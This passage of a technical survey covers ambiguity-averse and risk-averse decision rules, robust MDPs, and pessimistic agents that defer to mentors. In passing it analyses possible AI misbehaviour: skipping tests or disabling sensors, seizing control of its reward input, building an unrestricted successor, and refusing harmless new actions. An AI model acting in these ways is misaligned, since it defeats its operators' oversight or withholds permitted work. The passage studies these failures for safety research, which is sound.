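Galanis also partly defends ambiguity aversion, on the grounds that it is compatible with valuing information in a weaker sense. An agent values information in this sense if it prefers some mixture of the informed and uninformed choices to the uninformed choice alone. But the agent in the urn example does not, because mixing any share of the red bet into its plan lowers the plan's rating below $66.67.

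An artificial agent with this attitude could have a reason to switch off a sensor or skip a test. Its designer would probably consider that a worse fault than a lost bet, since the agent's operators may rely on the same observations.

### Ways to keep the plan

Economists and AI researchers have proposed several repairs. Each gives up something different.

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restricting the ambiguity set to be rectangular. This means that combining one prior's chances of each piece of news with another prior's chances after that news always gives a prior that is also in the set. The agent can then update every prior and never reverse a plan. Beissner and Zierhut (2022) prove in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* that a set is rectangular exactly when updating every prior gives the same result as updating only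 the priors that made the observed news most likely, or only those that made it least likely.

The set in the urn problem is not rectangular, and filling in the missing combinations adds urns that the agent knows are impossible. If the urn has no yellow balls, "not yellow" is certain. If it has no black balls, red is certain after "not yellow". Combining the two gives an urn with 90 red balls, although the agent knows there are 30. The opposite combination has 10 red balls, 20 black and 60 yellow. With this larger set, the agent values the plan to bet on black at $0 in the version where yellow pays, because all the balls might be red, and it plans to bet on red in both versions. It no longer reverses its plans, but it also no longer follows Ellsberg's pattern or uses its knowledge of the number of red balls. It would also need a different set if the announcement were about black instead of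 yellow.

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of priors but change how the agent updates it. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, chosen according to its plan and the options it had. If it planned to bet on black, it can update just the priors with at least 30 black balls. The chance of black is then at least 1/2, so black remains the better bet. If it planned to bet on red, it can update just the priors with at most 30 black balls.

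In this game, the agent could also keep both plans by updating only the prior with exactly 30 black balls. But suppose a third option pays $53 on either red or black, and the same as the other bets on yellow. The agent still prefers its original plans at the start. After learning "not yellow", it would switch to the $53 if it gave red and black an even chance. To keep its original plans, it must give black at least a 53% chance in one version of the game and red at least a 53% chance in the other. No single set of updated priors can meet both conditions.

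This approach abandons consequentialism. The agent can face the same ball and the same bets twice and choose differently because of a payment on yellow that it can no longer receive. Hanany and Klibanoff accept this as the natural consequence of preferences that link one branch to another. The updated set therefore reflects the agent's plan as well as its evidence, and it would mislead an operator who reads it as a statement of what the agent has learned.

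Bewley's agent has less trouble with updating, because it prefers one option to another only when that option is better under every prior. Both before and after the news, black is the better bet under priors with more than 30 black balls, and red is better under priors with fewer. The agent therefore prefers neither bet, and it continues with its plan if that is its default. Beissner and Zierhut prove that updating every prior is the only rule that guarantees dynamic consistency for agents of this type. Maximum-likelihood updating is the only rule that guarantees that news never creates new ambiguity. No single rule guarantees both properties for every set of priors, though both hold for rectangular sets.

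They also show that one agent's reversal can spread. Two traders agree on a plan that gives each of them one unit of a good in each of four possible outcomes. One trader has ambiguous beliefs about two of the outcomes and updates by maximum likelihood. News then rules out two outcomes, one of them ambiguous, and this trader now wants about 1.26 units in the remaining ambiguous outcome and 0.8 in the other. Prices move, and the second trader, an ordinary Bayesian whose preferences never change, abandons its plan as well. Judged by their initial preferences, both traders could have done better.

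Bewley's agent keeps its plan partly because it has so few preferences. Bewley's theory gives no reason to choose black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow in the first place, and if the agent's default had been red, it would have stayed with red. Beissner and Zierhut acknowledge that the assumption that an agent sticks to a default is controversial and that critics may find it has no axiomatic basis.

Marciano Siniscalchi's agent expects its preferences to change and plans around that. It foresees that it will bet on red after learning "not yellow", so it doesn't count on betting on black, and it pays for a commitment when one is available at a good price. The agent then follows the plan it makes, but it has given up the plan it likes best, and it still has a reason to avoid the news. Hanany and Klibanoff list Siniscalchi's model, along with Epstein and Schneider's, among those that cannot produce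 Ellsberg's choices in this game.

### An update that remembers other branches

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning under ambiguity that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for AI alignment research. Its update rule keeps the whole ambiguity set and still preserves the plan, because it stores two things that ordinary updating throws away.

The first is the probability that each model gave the observation. Suppose one model gave it 50% and another gave it 1%. Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the remaining possible outcomes in each model so that they add up to 1, and a maxmin agent then treats the two models as equally credible. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't rescale them, so they add up to 0.5 in one model and 0.01 in the other.

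This alone would make matters worse. The second model now gives tiny expected payoffs, so an agent looking for the minimum would concentrate on the model that the evidence counts against. The agent therefore also stores, for each model, the expected payoff that its plan would have earned in the branches that did not happen. If m is a model's unscaled probabilities and k is this stored payoff, the agent rates an action with payoffs f by

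$$V(f)=\min_{(m,k)}\left\{\sum_s m(s)f(s)+k\right\}.$$

(A final rescaling makes the numbers comparable to ordinary expectations and doesn't affect the ranking.)

When yellow pays and the ball is not yellow, the stored payoff for an urn with b black balls is $100 × (60 − b)/90. Betting on red adds $33.33, so the lowest total is $33.33, when b is 60. Betting on black adds $100 × b/90, so the total is $66.67 for every b. The agent therefore bets on black, as planned. When yellow pays nothing, the stored payoff is zero and the lowest totals are $33.33 for red and $0 for black, so the agent bets on red.

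The table shows what each agent does after hearing "not yellow", if its original set includes every split.

| Agent | Bet if yellow pays nothing | Bet if yellow pays $100 | Keeps its plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, updating every prior | Red | Red | Not where yellow pays |
| Maxmin, maximum likelihood | Black | Black | Not where yellow pays nothing |
| Maxmin, set enlarged to be rectangular | Red | Red | Yes, but it planned red in both |
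| Hanany and Klibanoff's updating | Red | Black | Yes |
| Bewley's, with the plan as default | As planned | As planned | Yes |
| Siniscalchi's, foreseeing its choice | Red | Red | Yes, but it planned red in both |
| Infra-Bayesian | Red | Black | Yes |

The infra-Bayesian agent also gives up consequentialism. Its updated state includes stored payoffs, which depend on its utility function, so two agents with the same models and evidence but different goals end up in different states. This makes it hard to separate such an agent's beliefs from its goals.

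Consistency with an earlier plan is also only as valuable as the models behind the plan. An agent may discover that none of its original models was correct, as when lever B jams. It then has good reason to reconsider everything, and a rule that requires consistency with the earlier plan could prevent it from doing so. The case for consistency is strongest when the plan already allowed for what the agent learns.

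### Rectangularity in robust MDPs

Robust MDPs usually rely on the same kind of fix as Epstein and Schneider's, called rectangularity. In its common form, each state has its own set of possible transition probabilities, and the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in any other.

This makes the problem easy to solve by working backwards. At each state, the algorithm already has the values of the possible next states, so it finds the transition probabilities in that state's set that give the lowest average. It then picks the action for which this worst average is highest. If the adversary's choice in one state limited its choices elsewhere, the algorithm would have to track that connection, and a state's value would depend on more than the state itself. Benyamine and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that this method works for all rewards in robust MDPs only if rectangularity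 holds.

A rectangular set can make an agent overcautious, much as in the example of the urn with 90 red balls. Suppose a taxi's route crosses two bridges, and the agent knows that exactly one has heavy traffic but not which. The average delay is 9 minutes on a busy bridge and 1 minute on a clear one. The expected total delay is therefore 10 minutes whichever bridge is busy, so it isn't ambiguous. But a rectangular set lets the adversary make both bridges busy, for a delay of 18 minutes. The robust agent would therefore take a detour that is certain to cause a 12-minute delay.

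Rectangularity also removes the benefit of learning during a run. Benyamine and colleagues note that with a convex rectangular set, the best worst-case return is the same whether the adversary fixes the transition probabilities once or changes them at every step. A policy that depends only on the current state can therefore achieve the best worst-case return. If the first bridge turns out to be busy, a person would conclude that the second is clear, but the robust taxi still expects the worst there.

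Such an agent has no reason to depart from its plan, but its consistency comes from planning from the start for combinations of events that it could have ruled out.

### Where the two repairs meet

Nested CVaR makes risk-averse agents consistent, and rectangular sets do the same for ambiguity-averse agents. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the two methods can produce the same agent. If an agent applies a suitable coherent risk measure at every step, its problem is equivalent to a robust MDP that limits how far the transition probabilities can deviate from the agent's estimates.

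In the dual form of CVaR, an adversary alters the transition probabilities. Nested CVaR starts afresh at every step, so the adversary can multiply these probabilities by a new factor of up to 1/α each time. Its choice at one step doesn't limit its choices at others, so the set of altered transition probabilities is rectangular.

The ten fair coins from the discussion of nested CVaR are an example. At α = 0.5, the adversary can double the chance of losing each flip, which makes every loss certain and gives the score of −10. A robust MDP gives the same score if each coin can have any chance of losing, chosen separately. The compounding pessimism of nested CVaR and the overcaution of rectangular sets are therefore the same phenomenon. Osogami also proves the corresponding result for exponential utility, where the robust agent's adversary incurs a relative-entropy penalty.

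Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, later extended this link to problems with general state and action spaces and unbounded costs. They show that applying a suitable risk measure recursively leads to a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the next states. When the horizon is infinite, the best policy depends only on the current state. They also connect the recursive objective to a distributionally robust MDP, in which the ambiguity concerns the probability distributions that drive the transitions. This connection lets the objective be interpreted over the whole run, which nested risk measures otherwise don't allow.

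In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) model the robust problem as a game in which the agent moves first and nature responds. They identify ambiguity sets for which this problem coincides with minimising a coherent risk measure.

An observer can't tell from one of these agents' actions whether its designer had risk or ambiguity in mind. The two designs can still start to behave differently as the agent learns, because data can shrink an ambiguity set but leave α unchanged.

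### Which attitudes dynamic programming allows

Benyamine and colleagues study a large class of agents, those that apply a risk measure to a policy's expected return across models. They prove that almost no risk measure between the ordinary mean and the worst case lets these agents plan backwards over states, a method known as dynamic programming.

It matters whether the transition probabilities stay fixed during a run. They are static if nature draws them once for the whole run, and resampled if it draws them independently at every step. Lever B is static because it is either good on every pull or bad on every pull. If someone secretly replaced B before each pull with a randomly chosen good or bad version, it would be resampled and would behave just like lever A.

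In the paper's simplest example, the agent has no choices to make. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the starting state. At each step it stays there with probability X and otherwise moves to a final state that gives no reward. X is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each reward counts half as much as the one before.

If X is static, the expected return for a given X is 1 + X/2 + (X/2)² + …, which equals 2/(2 − X). Averaging over X gives

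$$\int_0^1\frac{2}{2-x}\,dx=2\log 2\approx 1.386 .$$

Dynamic programming would require this number, 2 log 2 (about 1.386), to satisfy the Bellman equation. The value of the starting state should equal 1 plus half of that same value times the average chance of remaining, which is 1/2. But 1 + ½ × ½ × 2 log 2 is about 1.347, so the equation fails.

The equation fails because remaining in the state is evidence about X. After the agent remains for one step, its average estimate of X rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and its expected return from then on is about 1.545. Using this as the future value gives 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.545, which is the correct 1.386. The state's value therefore changes over time, and no single number can be right for it. If X is resampled at each step, remaining is not evidence about the next draw, so the state's value is always 4/3 and the equation holds.

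The agent in this example only averages, so caution doesn't cause the failure. An ordinary Bayesian who faces a fixed but unknown environment can't plan over states alone either. Planning over states alone does work for the worst case, X = 0, where the state is worth 1 and 1 + ½ × 0 × 1 = 1. It also works for the best case, X = 1, where the state is worth 2 and 1 + ½ × 1 × 2 = 2.

The main theorem covers risk measures that are law-invariant and monotone, meaning they never give a lower rating to a payoff that is at least as good in every case. Benyamine and colleagues require the Bellman equation to hold for every MDP in which the uncertainty about each state is independent of the others and the possible transition probabilities form a convex set. Apart from trivial measures that give everything the same rating, only the worst case and the best case satisfy this when transition probabilities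 are static. When they are resampled, the mean also satisfies it.

The theorem already assumes independence between states, which is the probabilistic counterpart of rectangularity, the assumption that makes robust MDPs work. The proof first derives two consequences of the Bellman equation. Multiplying a payoff by a positive number must multiply its rating by the same number, and the rating of a sum of independent payoffs must equal the sum of their ratings.

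CVaR fails the second condition. At α = 0.5, it values a fair coin worth +1 or −1 at −1, so ten such coins would have to be valued at −10, but their static CVaR is −2.46. Exponential utility fails the first condition. With θ = 10, it values a fair gamble on ±10 at −4.34, so it would have to value one on ±20 at twice that, −8.68, but the actual value is −13.25.

An earlier theorem on additive measures then implies that any remaining candidate is a mixture of exponential-utility ratings with different degrees of risk aversion. The scaling condition eliminates all of these except mixtures of the worst case, the mean and the best case. To eliminate these mixtures, Benyamine and colleagues prove that the rating of a product of independent non-negative payoffs must equal the product of their ratings. For example, a rule that gives two thirds of its weight to the worst case and one third to the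 best could explain Ellsberg's choices, but it fails this condition. It rates a payoff that ranges from 0 to 1 at 1/3. The product of two such independent payoffs also ranges from 0 to 1, so the rule rates it at 1/3 too, but the condition requires 1/9.

A second theorem replaces monotonicity with a form of continuity, under which small changes in a distribution can't cause large changes in its rating. This also rules out using the worst or best case as the measure, since even a tiny chance of an extreme outcome can change either one completely. Only the mean meets the theorem's conditions when transition probabilities are resampled, and no measure meets them when the probabilities are static.

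These results help explain why researchers have found fast general algorithms for robust MDPs but not for many of the more moderate alternatives. Maximising the average return over just two fixed candidate models is NP-hard, and so is maximising the value at risk over models, which means that no known algorithm solves every case of either problem efficiently. When the Bellman equations hold, an optimal policy needs only the current state, and standard methods converge to it at a steady rate.

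The theorem doesn't rule out moderate caution about models. Benyamine and colleagues mention several ways around it, including using nested measures, which are not law-invariant, and optimising the policy directly by gradient methods. They also suggest adding information to the state. For an agent that only averages, adding its current belief is enough. In the example, the agent would record how long it has remained, so the figures 1.386 and 1.545 would belong to two different states.

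A Bayes-adaptive MDP adds the agent's belief to the state and averages the models together, which leaves no separate uncertainty about models for the risk measure to act on. The agent that was cautious over models pulled lever A, the one it understands, but once its belief is part of the state, the two levers look the same for a single pull and it has no reason to prefer A. To keep the original preference, the designer has to keep the models separate or apply caution to the belief at every step, which brings back the compounding.

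### How these reversals differ from those of CVaR

Chow and colleagues showed that a static CVaR agent acts like a maxmin agent whose adversary has one budget for the whole run. A set with a shared budget isn't rectangular, because whatever the adversary uses in one place is unavailable in another. The CVaR agent's reversals are related to the urn reversal but aren't the same, because the CVaR agent updates its set differently.

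In the earlier coin example, an agent with α = 0.75 loses 10 on tails, and on heads chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble on +20 or −5. It plans to take the 0, but after heads it gambles. Its adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 4/3, so its set of distributions includes one with probability 2/3 on tails and 1/3 on the −5. If a maxmin agent starts with this set and updates every distribution in it after heads, one of them makes the −5 certain, so the agent rates the gamble at −5 and keeps to its plan. The CVaR agent instead builds a new set around its updated odds, in which the −5 has a probability of at most 2/3. It rates the gamble at 3.33 and takes it.

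The CVaR agent reverses here because it gives its adversary a fresh budget that is too small for the branch it has reached. After bad news, a fresh budget can be too large. An agent that updates every prior can err only toward pessimism, because it looks for the worst prior again after the news and so never rates an option higher than the worst prior for its original plan would. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the original plan was to gamble after bad news, but both agents take the sure 0.

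A more pessimistic agent isn't necessarily more cautious, though. In the urn example, the added pessimism makes the agent switch from a bet whose odds were known at the start to one whose odds were unknown.

Both agents can keep their plans by storing information about the branches that did not happen. The CVaR agent needs its original target and the reward so far. The infra-Bayesian agent needs a stored payoff for every model in its set, and these payoffs are much harder to inspect when there are many models.

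Data also affect the two kinds of reversal differently. If the agent at the urn learned that there were between 29 and 31 black balls, it would still change its bet after "not yellow", but it would pay at most $1.11 to avoid the news, compared with $33.33 when it knew nothing about the split. If it learned the exact number, the reversal would disappear. The CVaR agent in the coin example knew all the odds from the start, so more data would not stop it from gambling.

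## Theorems about agents that learn

An ambiguity set can shrink as data come in, but only if the agent takes the actions that produce the data. Theorems about learning agents therefore cover how much caution remains after a given amount of evidence and whether a cautious agent will gather that evidence.

### A hundred pulls

Suppose an agent has 100 turns, and on each one it can pull either of the two levers or take a third option that always pays 0. A new coin toss decides lever A's payoff at every pull, while lever B's payoff is fixed but unknown. The two levers had the same CVaR for a single pull. Over 100 pulls of A, most of the wins and losses cancel, and the total has a CVaR of about −80 at α = 0.5. If B's payoff is a loss, the agent loses on every pull, so the CVaR for 100 pulls of B is −1,000.

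The agent can also try B once and then decide. If B gives +10, the agent keeps pulling it and ends up with 1,000. If B gives −10, the agent switches to the safe option and ends up with −10.

| Plan | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.6 | Lowest mean over models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever A every time | 0 | −80 | −64 | 0 |
| Lever B every time | 0 | −1,000 | −667 | −1,000 |
| Safe option every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
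| Try B once, then decide | 495 | −10 | 158 | −10 |

The trial has a high expected value, but the maxmin agent refuses it because the trial loses 10 if B is bad and the safe option loses nothing. The agent therefore learns nothing about B, so it has the same ambiguity set the next day and refuses again.

The CVaR agent also refuses at α = 0.5. At α = 0.6, the worst 60% of outcomes include a little of the good version, and the score is (0.5 × −10 + 0.1 × 1,000) / 0.6 = 158, so the agent accepts. It switches from refusing to accepting at α = 0.505.

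The maxmin agent's refusal depends on a very wide ambiguity set. If every prior in the set gave the good version at least a 1% chance, the trial's lowest mean would be 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1, and the agent would pull B.

Another approach is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is the gap between what a plan earns and what the best plan would have earned in the same environment. Always taking the safe option has a regret of 1,000 if B is good, while the trial has a regret of only 10 if B is bad. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies this criterion to robust MDPs. The method computes a small set of policies in advance, each suited to a different part of the ambiguity set, and chooses among them using evidence gathered during operation. Operators can then check every policy before the agent uses it, although finding the best set of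 policies is computationally hard.

Economists have studied this trap as a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's action is best given the player's beliefs, and the feedback from that action never contradicts those beliefs. An agent that never pulls B is in this position. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, proves that more informative feedback can only reduce the number of such equilibria. Watching someone else pull B would give the agent such feedback.

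### Why a cautious learner needs a mentor

Trying B carries little risk because the agent can lose only 10. But if the first pull might wreck the machine for good, the agent can't safely experiment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the extreme case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell them apart. No learning rule can guarantee a good result here. Most theorems about learning avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake.

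The alternative is to let the agent ask a mentor for help, where the mentor is a human or a trusted policy. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that even with a mentor, and without further assumptions, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also proved a positive result for mentors whose behaviour comes from a class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

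The later paper extends this to agents that seek reward in environments with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. It also assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. The agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor and its number of requests then both grow more slowly than time.

If n numbers describe a state, the bound on total regret after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), which is only slightly slower than linear growth when n is large. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps when n = 1 and about four million times as many when n = 10.

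### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020) combined a mentor with worst-case reasoning in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent starts with a countable class of world-models, each with a prior weight that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Each model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. These can depend on the whole history, so the environment doesn't have to be an MDP with a manageable number of states.

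At each step, the agent ranks the models by their current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. It scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these models, and it prefers the policy with the highest score. A β closer to 1 includes more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

This agent uses both a prior and a worst case. Suppose it is 90% confident that lever B is good. At β = 0.8, its set contains only the model in which B is good, so it pulls B. At β = 0.95, the set also includes the model in which B is bad, and the agent won't pull B on its own initiative. Because the rule discards models only for being unlikely, a model that predicts a disaster can drop out of the set if its weight is less than 1 − β, however bad the disaster.

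To decide whether to ask for help, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy from its current beliefs. It calculates the expected reward of following that policy in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over if the agent's worst-case value is zero, the lowest reward possible.

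Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The main step is to show that, if the true environment is in the class, every model that stays in the top set ends up correctly predicting what happens on the course the agent is following, so the agent's pessimism about that course disappears. The models can still disagree about actions that nobody takes.

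The theorem gives no rate. It also compares the agent with the mentor starting from whatever situation the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent already in Hell satisfies guarantees of this form, because no policy can do better from there.

### Events without precedent

The safety theorem covers any event E that has not happened yet and that a program can recognise from the history. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time goes to zero, even if the designers never described or thought of E.

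The proof uses an imaginary environment, μ_E, that behaves exactly like the true environment μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so observations don't change the ratio of their weights, c_E. If β is high enough, μ_E stays in the agent's set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action, or hands over to the mentor if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

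This argument requires the weight of the true model not to fall too far. By a standard inequality, the probability that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value w(μ) is at most 1/c. The result is

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

If the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and μ_E with a thousandth of that, β has to be 0.9999999 for the bound to reach 99%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the weight of the true model before the agent takes over.

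The mentor can still cause E, and the agent's earlier actions may have contributed. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice as much reward as tails. At any β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices are biased. E is then certain to happen, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost never takes the action that completes it, so the mentor usually must. Trust in the mentor therefore has to extend to situations that the agent has largely created.

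Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about an agent that might seize control of its own reward. Its experience could fit two models equally well. In one, reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard, and in the other, it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from taking over the keyboard to test which model is right. The pessimistic agent would judge that plan by the second model, under which it presumably earns little reward. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as motivation and don't claim that it settles the matter.

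### What the proofs require

Much of the agent's safety depends on which models are in the class. If the class contained only the good and bad versions of lever B, no model would predict trouble after a first-time event, so worst-case reasoning would give the agent no reason to avoid one. For every event that matters, the class must contain a version of the true environment in which reward stops after that event. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every program within certain limits on time and memory, so the theorem doesn't cover events that take more computation than this to recognise.

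The true environment must also be in the model class. If lever B can jam and no model allows for this, a jam may shift weight towards models that are all wrong. The top models may then never come to agree with reality, and copies of them with an imagined punishment added are no more reliable.

Rewards in the true environment must stay above zero by some fixed margin. Otherwise the imagined punishment might be no worse than what the agent already experiences, and the agent could keep handing over to the mentor. The mentor's policy must also be among the policies the agent considers possible. The general version of the agent is computationally intractable.

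### The same caution from a single prior

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains similar results without an ambiguity set. The agent has one prior over all computable environments and maximises expected reward. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards near 1, trying something new can raise its reward only slightly but could, as far as it knows, lead to −L.

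If the agent assigns probability p to reward being −L from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value is −1 or below, so with L = 999, a p of 0.2% is enough to trigger a takeover. The prior gives substantial probability to reward collapsing to −L at moments that a short program can single out, such as the first time a simple event occurs. Ebtekar and Cohen call this Knightian uncertainty, although the agent assigns a probability to everything.

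They prove that the agent never causes a simple event E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Unlike the bound in the earlier theorem, this condition doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true environment. But L has to double for every extra bit in K(E), and their limit on the expected number of safety handovers is proportional to L. Protecting against events that take ten more bits to describe therefore raises that limit about a thousandfold.

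The agent also hands control to its mentors at random, to learn from them. The probability of starting such a handover is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. On all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor would from the same position.

An agent can therefore respect precedent without being ambiguity-averse in the maxmin sense, because a broad prior and a lopsided range of rewards can have the same effect. The drawback is also similar. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never attempt something that no mentor can achieve.

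### Caution that fades and caution that stays

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) applies CVaR over models instead of outcomes at every step of planning, using the agent's current posterior (its updated distribution over models). In the worked figures here, a lower α means more caution, the reverse of the paper's convention.

They prove that the agent underestimates the value of a fixed policy by an amount that, on average, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N observations. For one more pull of lever A at α = 0.5, the gap is about 0.8 after 100 pulls and 0.08 after 10,000. The agent's caution about outcomes does not shrink as it gathers more observations.

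The agent's caution fades as it learns, but the random error in its estimate shrinks at the same rate. At α = 0.5, the agent has about a one in five chance of overestimating lever A's mean, whether it has seen 100 pulls or 10,000. At α = 0.05, the chance is about one in fifty. The agent therefore doesn't grow reckless as it learns, though a lucky sample can still mislead it.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* for exponential utility applied across models. Once the agent's belief concentrates on the true MDP, its best policy is the same as a risk-neutral agent's. Before then, the two agents may behave very differently, and the cautious one tends to explore less.

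The problem of lever B arises here too. Wang and Zhou's theorem assumes that data keep accumulating for every action the policy takes. An agent that never pulls B gets no data about B, so its caution about B doesn't fade. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that an agent explores too little if it always chooses the best action by this cautious measure, and they add some randomness.

Their algorithm draws about 1/α models from the posterior and applies CVaR to that sample. At α = 0.5 it draws two models. If the agent is comparing one pull of B with the safe option, it pulls B only if both draws are the good version, which has a probability of 1/4. The chance that it tries B at least once in ten rounds is 94%. At α = 0.1 it draws ten models, and the chance that it pulls B in any given round is about 1 in 1,000.

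Wang and Zhou prove regret bounds that grow roughly as √T for simpler problems, where actions don't affect later states. For full reinforcement learning, they had to add an exploration bonus to get a comparable bound. In simulations of a slippery grid with holes, strong caution about models (a low α) worked best when mistakes were hard to undo. The best of four α values was 0.01 when the agent had a 10% chance per step of climbing out of a hole, and 0.2 when the chance was 60% or 80%.

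### Regret measured against a worst case

For agents with ambiguity sets, researchers have to choose a benchmark for measuring lost reward. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure regret against the highest worst-case reward achievable under a true model. A model in their framework gives a set of possible distributions for each action. Nature can choose a different distribution from this set each time, even in response to the agent's past actions. The model is true if nature always chooses from within the set.

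This makes it easier for the class to contain a true model. A household robot's model can be true if it gives accurate probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for how people behave. Several models can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them earns, on average, at least nearly as much as the most favourable one guarantees.

What the agent must learn depends on how the designer represents uncertainty about lever B. If there are two models, one in which B always pays +10 and one in which it always pays −10, the agent must find out which is true to achieve low regret, because always taking the safe option would forgo 10 per turn if B is good. If there is instead a single model in which B may pay either amount at any pull, the best guaranteed reward is 0. The agent can then take the safe option forever with no regret, even if B would in fact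 always pay +10.

For robust MDPs with a limited number of states and actions, Appel and Kosoy's regret bound grows roughly as √T over T runs, while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same bound.

*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm, but for a different problem. The agent learns in a training environment and must prepare for the worst environment within some distance of it. It is pessimistic about how deployment may differ from training, but it is optimistic about actions it has rarely tried in training and gives them a bonus. *ORVIT* (2025) uses the same setting and the same measure of regret.

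The difficulty comes from states that are rare in training but may be common in deployment. He et al. measure this mismatch with a ratio and prove that learning can become exponentially hard if the ratio has no upper limit. Their lower bounds show that no algorithm can avoid depending on the ratio. The optimism does little harm in training because every run starts afresh, but it would be unsuitable for an agent whose mistakes are permanent.

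### When the familiar course is the harmful one

In the lever examples, the safe option is also the one the agent understands, but this isn't always the case. Suppose lever A loses 55% of the time, for a known average of −1 per pull. The agent can also walk away, which actually yields 0 per turn, but the agent knows only that walking away yields some fixed amount from −2 to 0.

Over 100 turns, the lowest mean total is −100 for lever A and −200 for walking away. The ambiguity-averse maxmin agent therefore keeps pulling, although it knows that the lever loses on average. It won't walk away for one turn to see what happens, because the worst case would then be −101. A CVaR agent at α = 0.5 that treats every payoff from −2 to 0 per turn for walking away as equally likely scores the lever at about −179 and walking away at −150, so it leaves.

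The same could happen with an AI agent that runs a polluting plant and has never shut it down. The agent can estimate the harm precisely from years of data, but the effects of a shutdown are uncertain. Ambiguity aversion favours the options that the data cover, which are mostly things people have done before. The theory of ambiguity aversion doesn't determine which option is the safe default, so someone has to decide that.

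A mentor helps only partly. Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not protect against a harm that has already happened once. In Ebtekar and Cohen's version, the guarantee for an event weakens as the event recurs, so it may no longer stop the agent from copying a bad habit of its mentors. The first shutdown would also be unprecedented, so the agent would be reluctant to carry it out and a mentor would have to do it.

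Greater aversion to uncertainty doesn't always make agents more likely to stick with familiar actions, however. Formenti shows that it can remove a self-confirming equilibrium when players suspect that all their models are wrong, because they may then doubt even the action they already take. If players observe their own payoffs and trust those observations, greater aversion again favors the familiar action.

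### From ideal agents to trained ones

None of these theorems establishes that a large trained system is safe, even if its designers train it to be pessimistic. A neural network doesn't come with a list of world-models and weights, so nobody can check whether the true environment is on the list, or how much weight the network gives to the possibility that reward ends after some event. Without those numbers, a designer can't work out how high β or L needs to be.

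The proofs also assume that the agent finds the best policy for its cautious objective. Training produces a policy that did well on the training data, but it may behave quite differently in unfamiliar situations, where the safety theorems are supposed to help. Ebtekar and Cohen cite research suggesting that deep networks succeed because they approximate the kind of universal prediction that the theory uses. If so, existing methods might be adaptable, but an approximation that is good on average could still be poor at the rare moments that matter.

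The theorems are more useful for finding problems to test for. An agent might refuse harmless new actions, copy a mentor's bad habits or lead a mentor into a situation the mentor can't handle. Ebtekar and Cohen add that their agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

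## Tests of distributional reinforcement learning

A trained risk-averse agent has to estimate the probabilities of its outcomes. The standard method is distributional reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the whole distribution of the return instead of only its mean. The designer can then compute CVaR from that distribution and use it to choose actions. This works only if the rule for choosing actions suits the objective and the learned distribution matches the risks in the environment, and researchers have found problems with both.

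### How an agent learns a distribution

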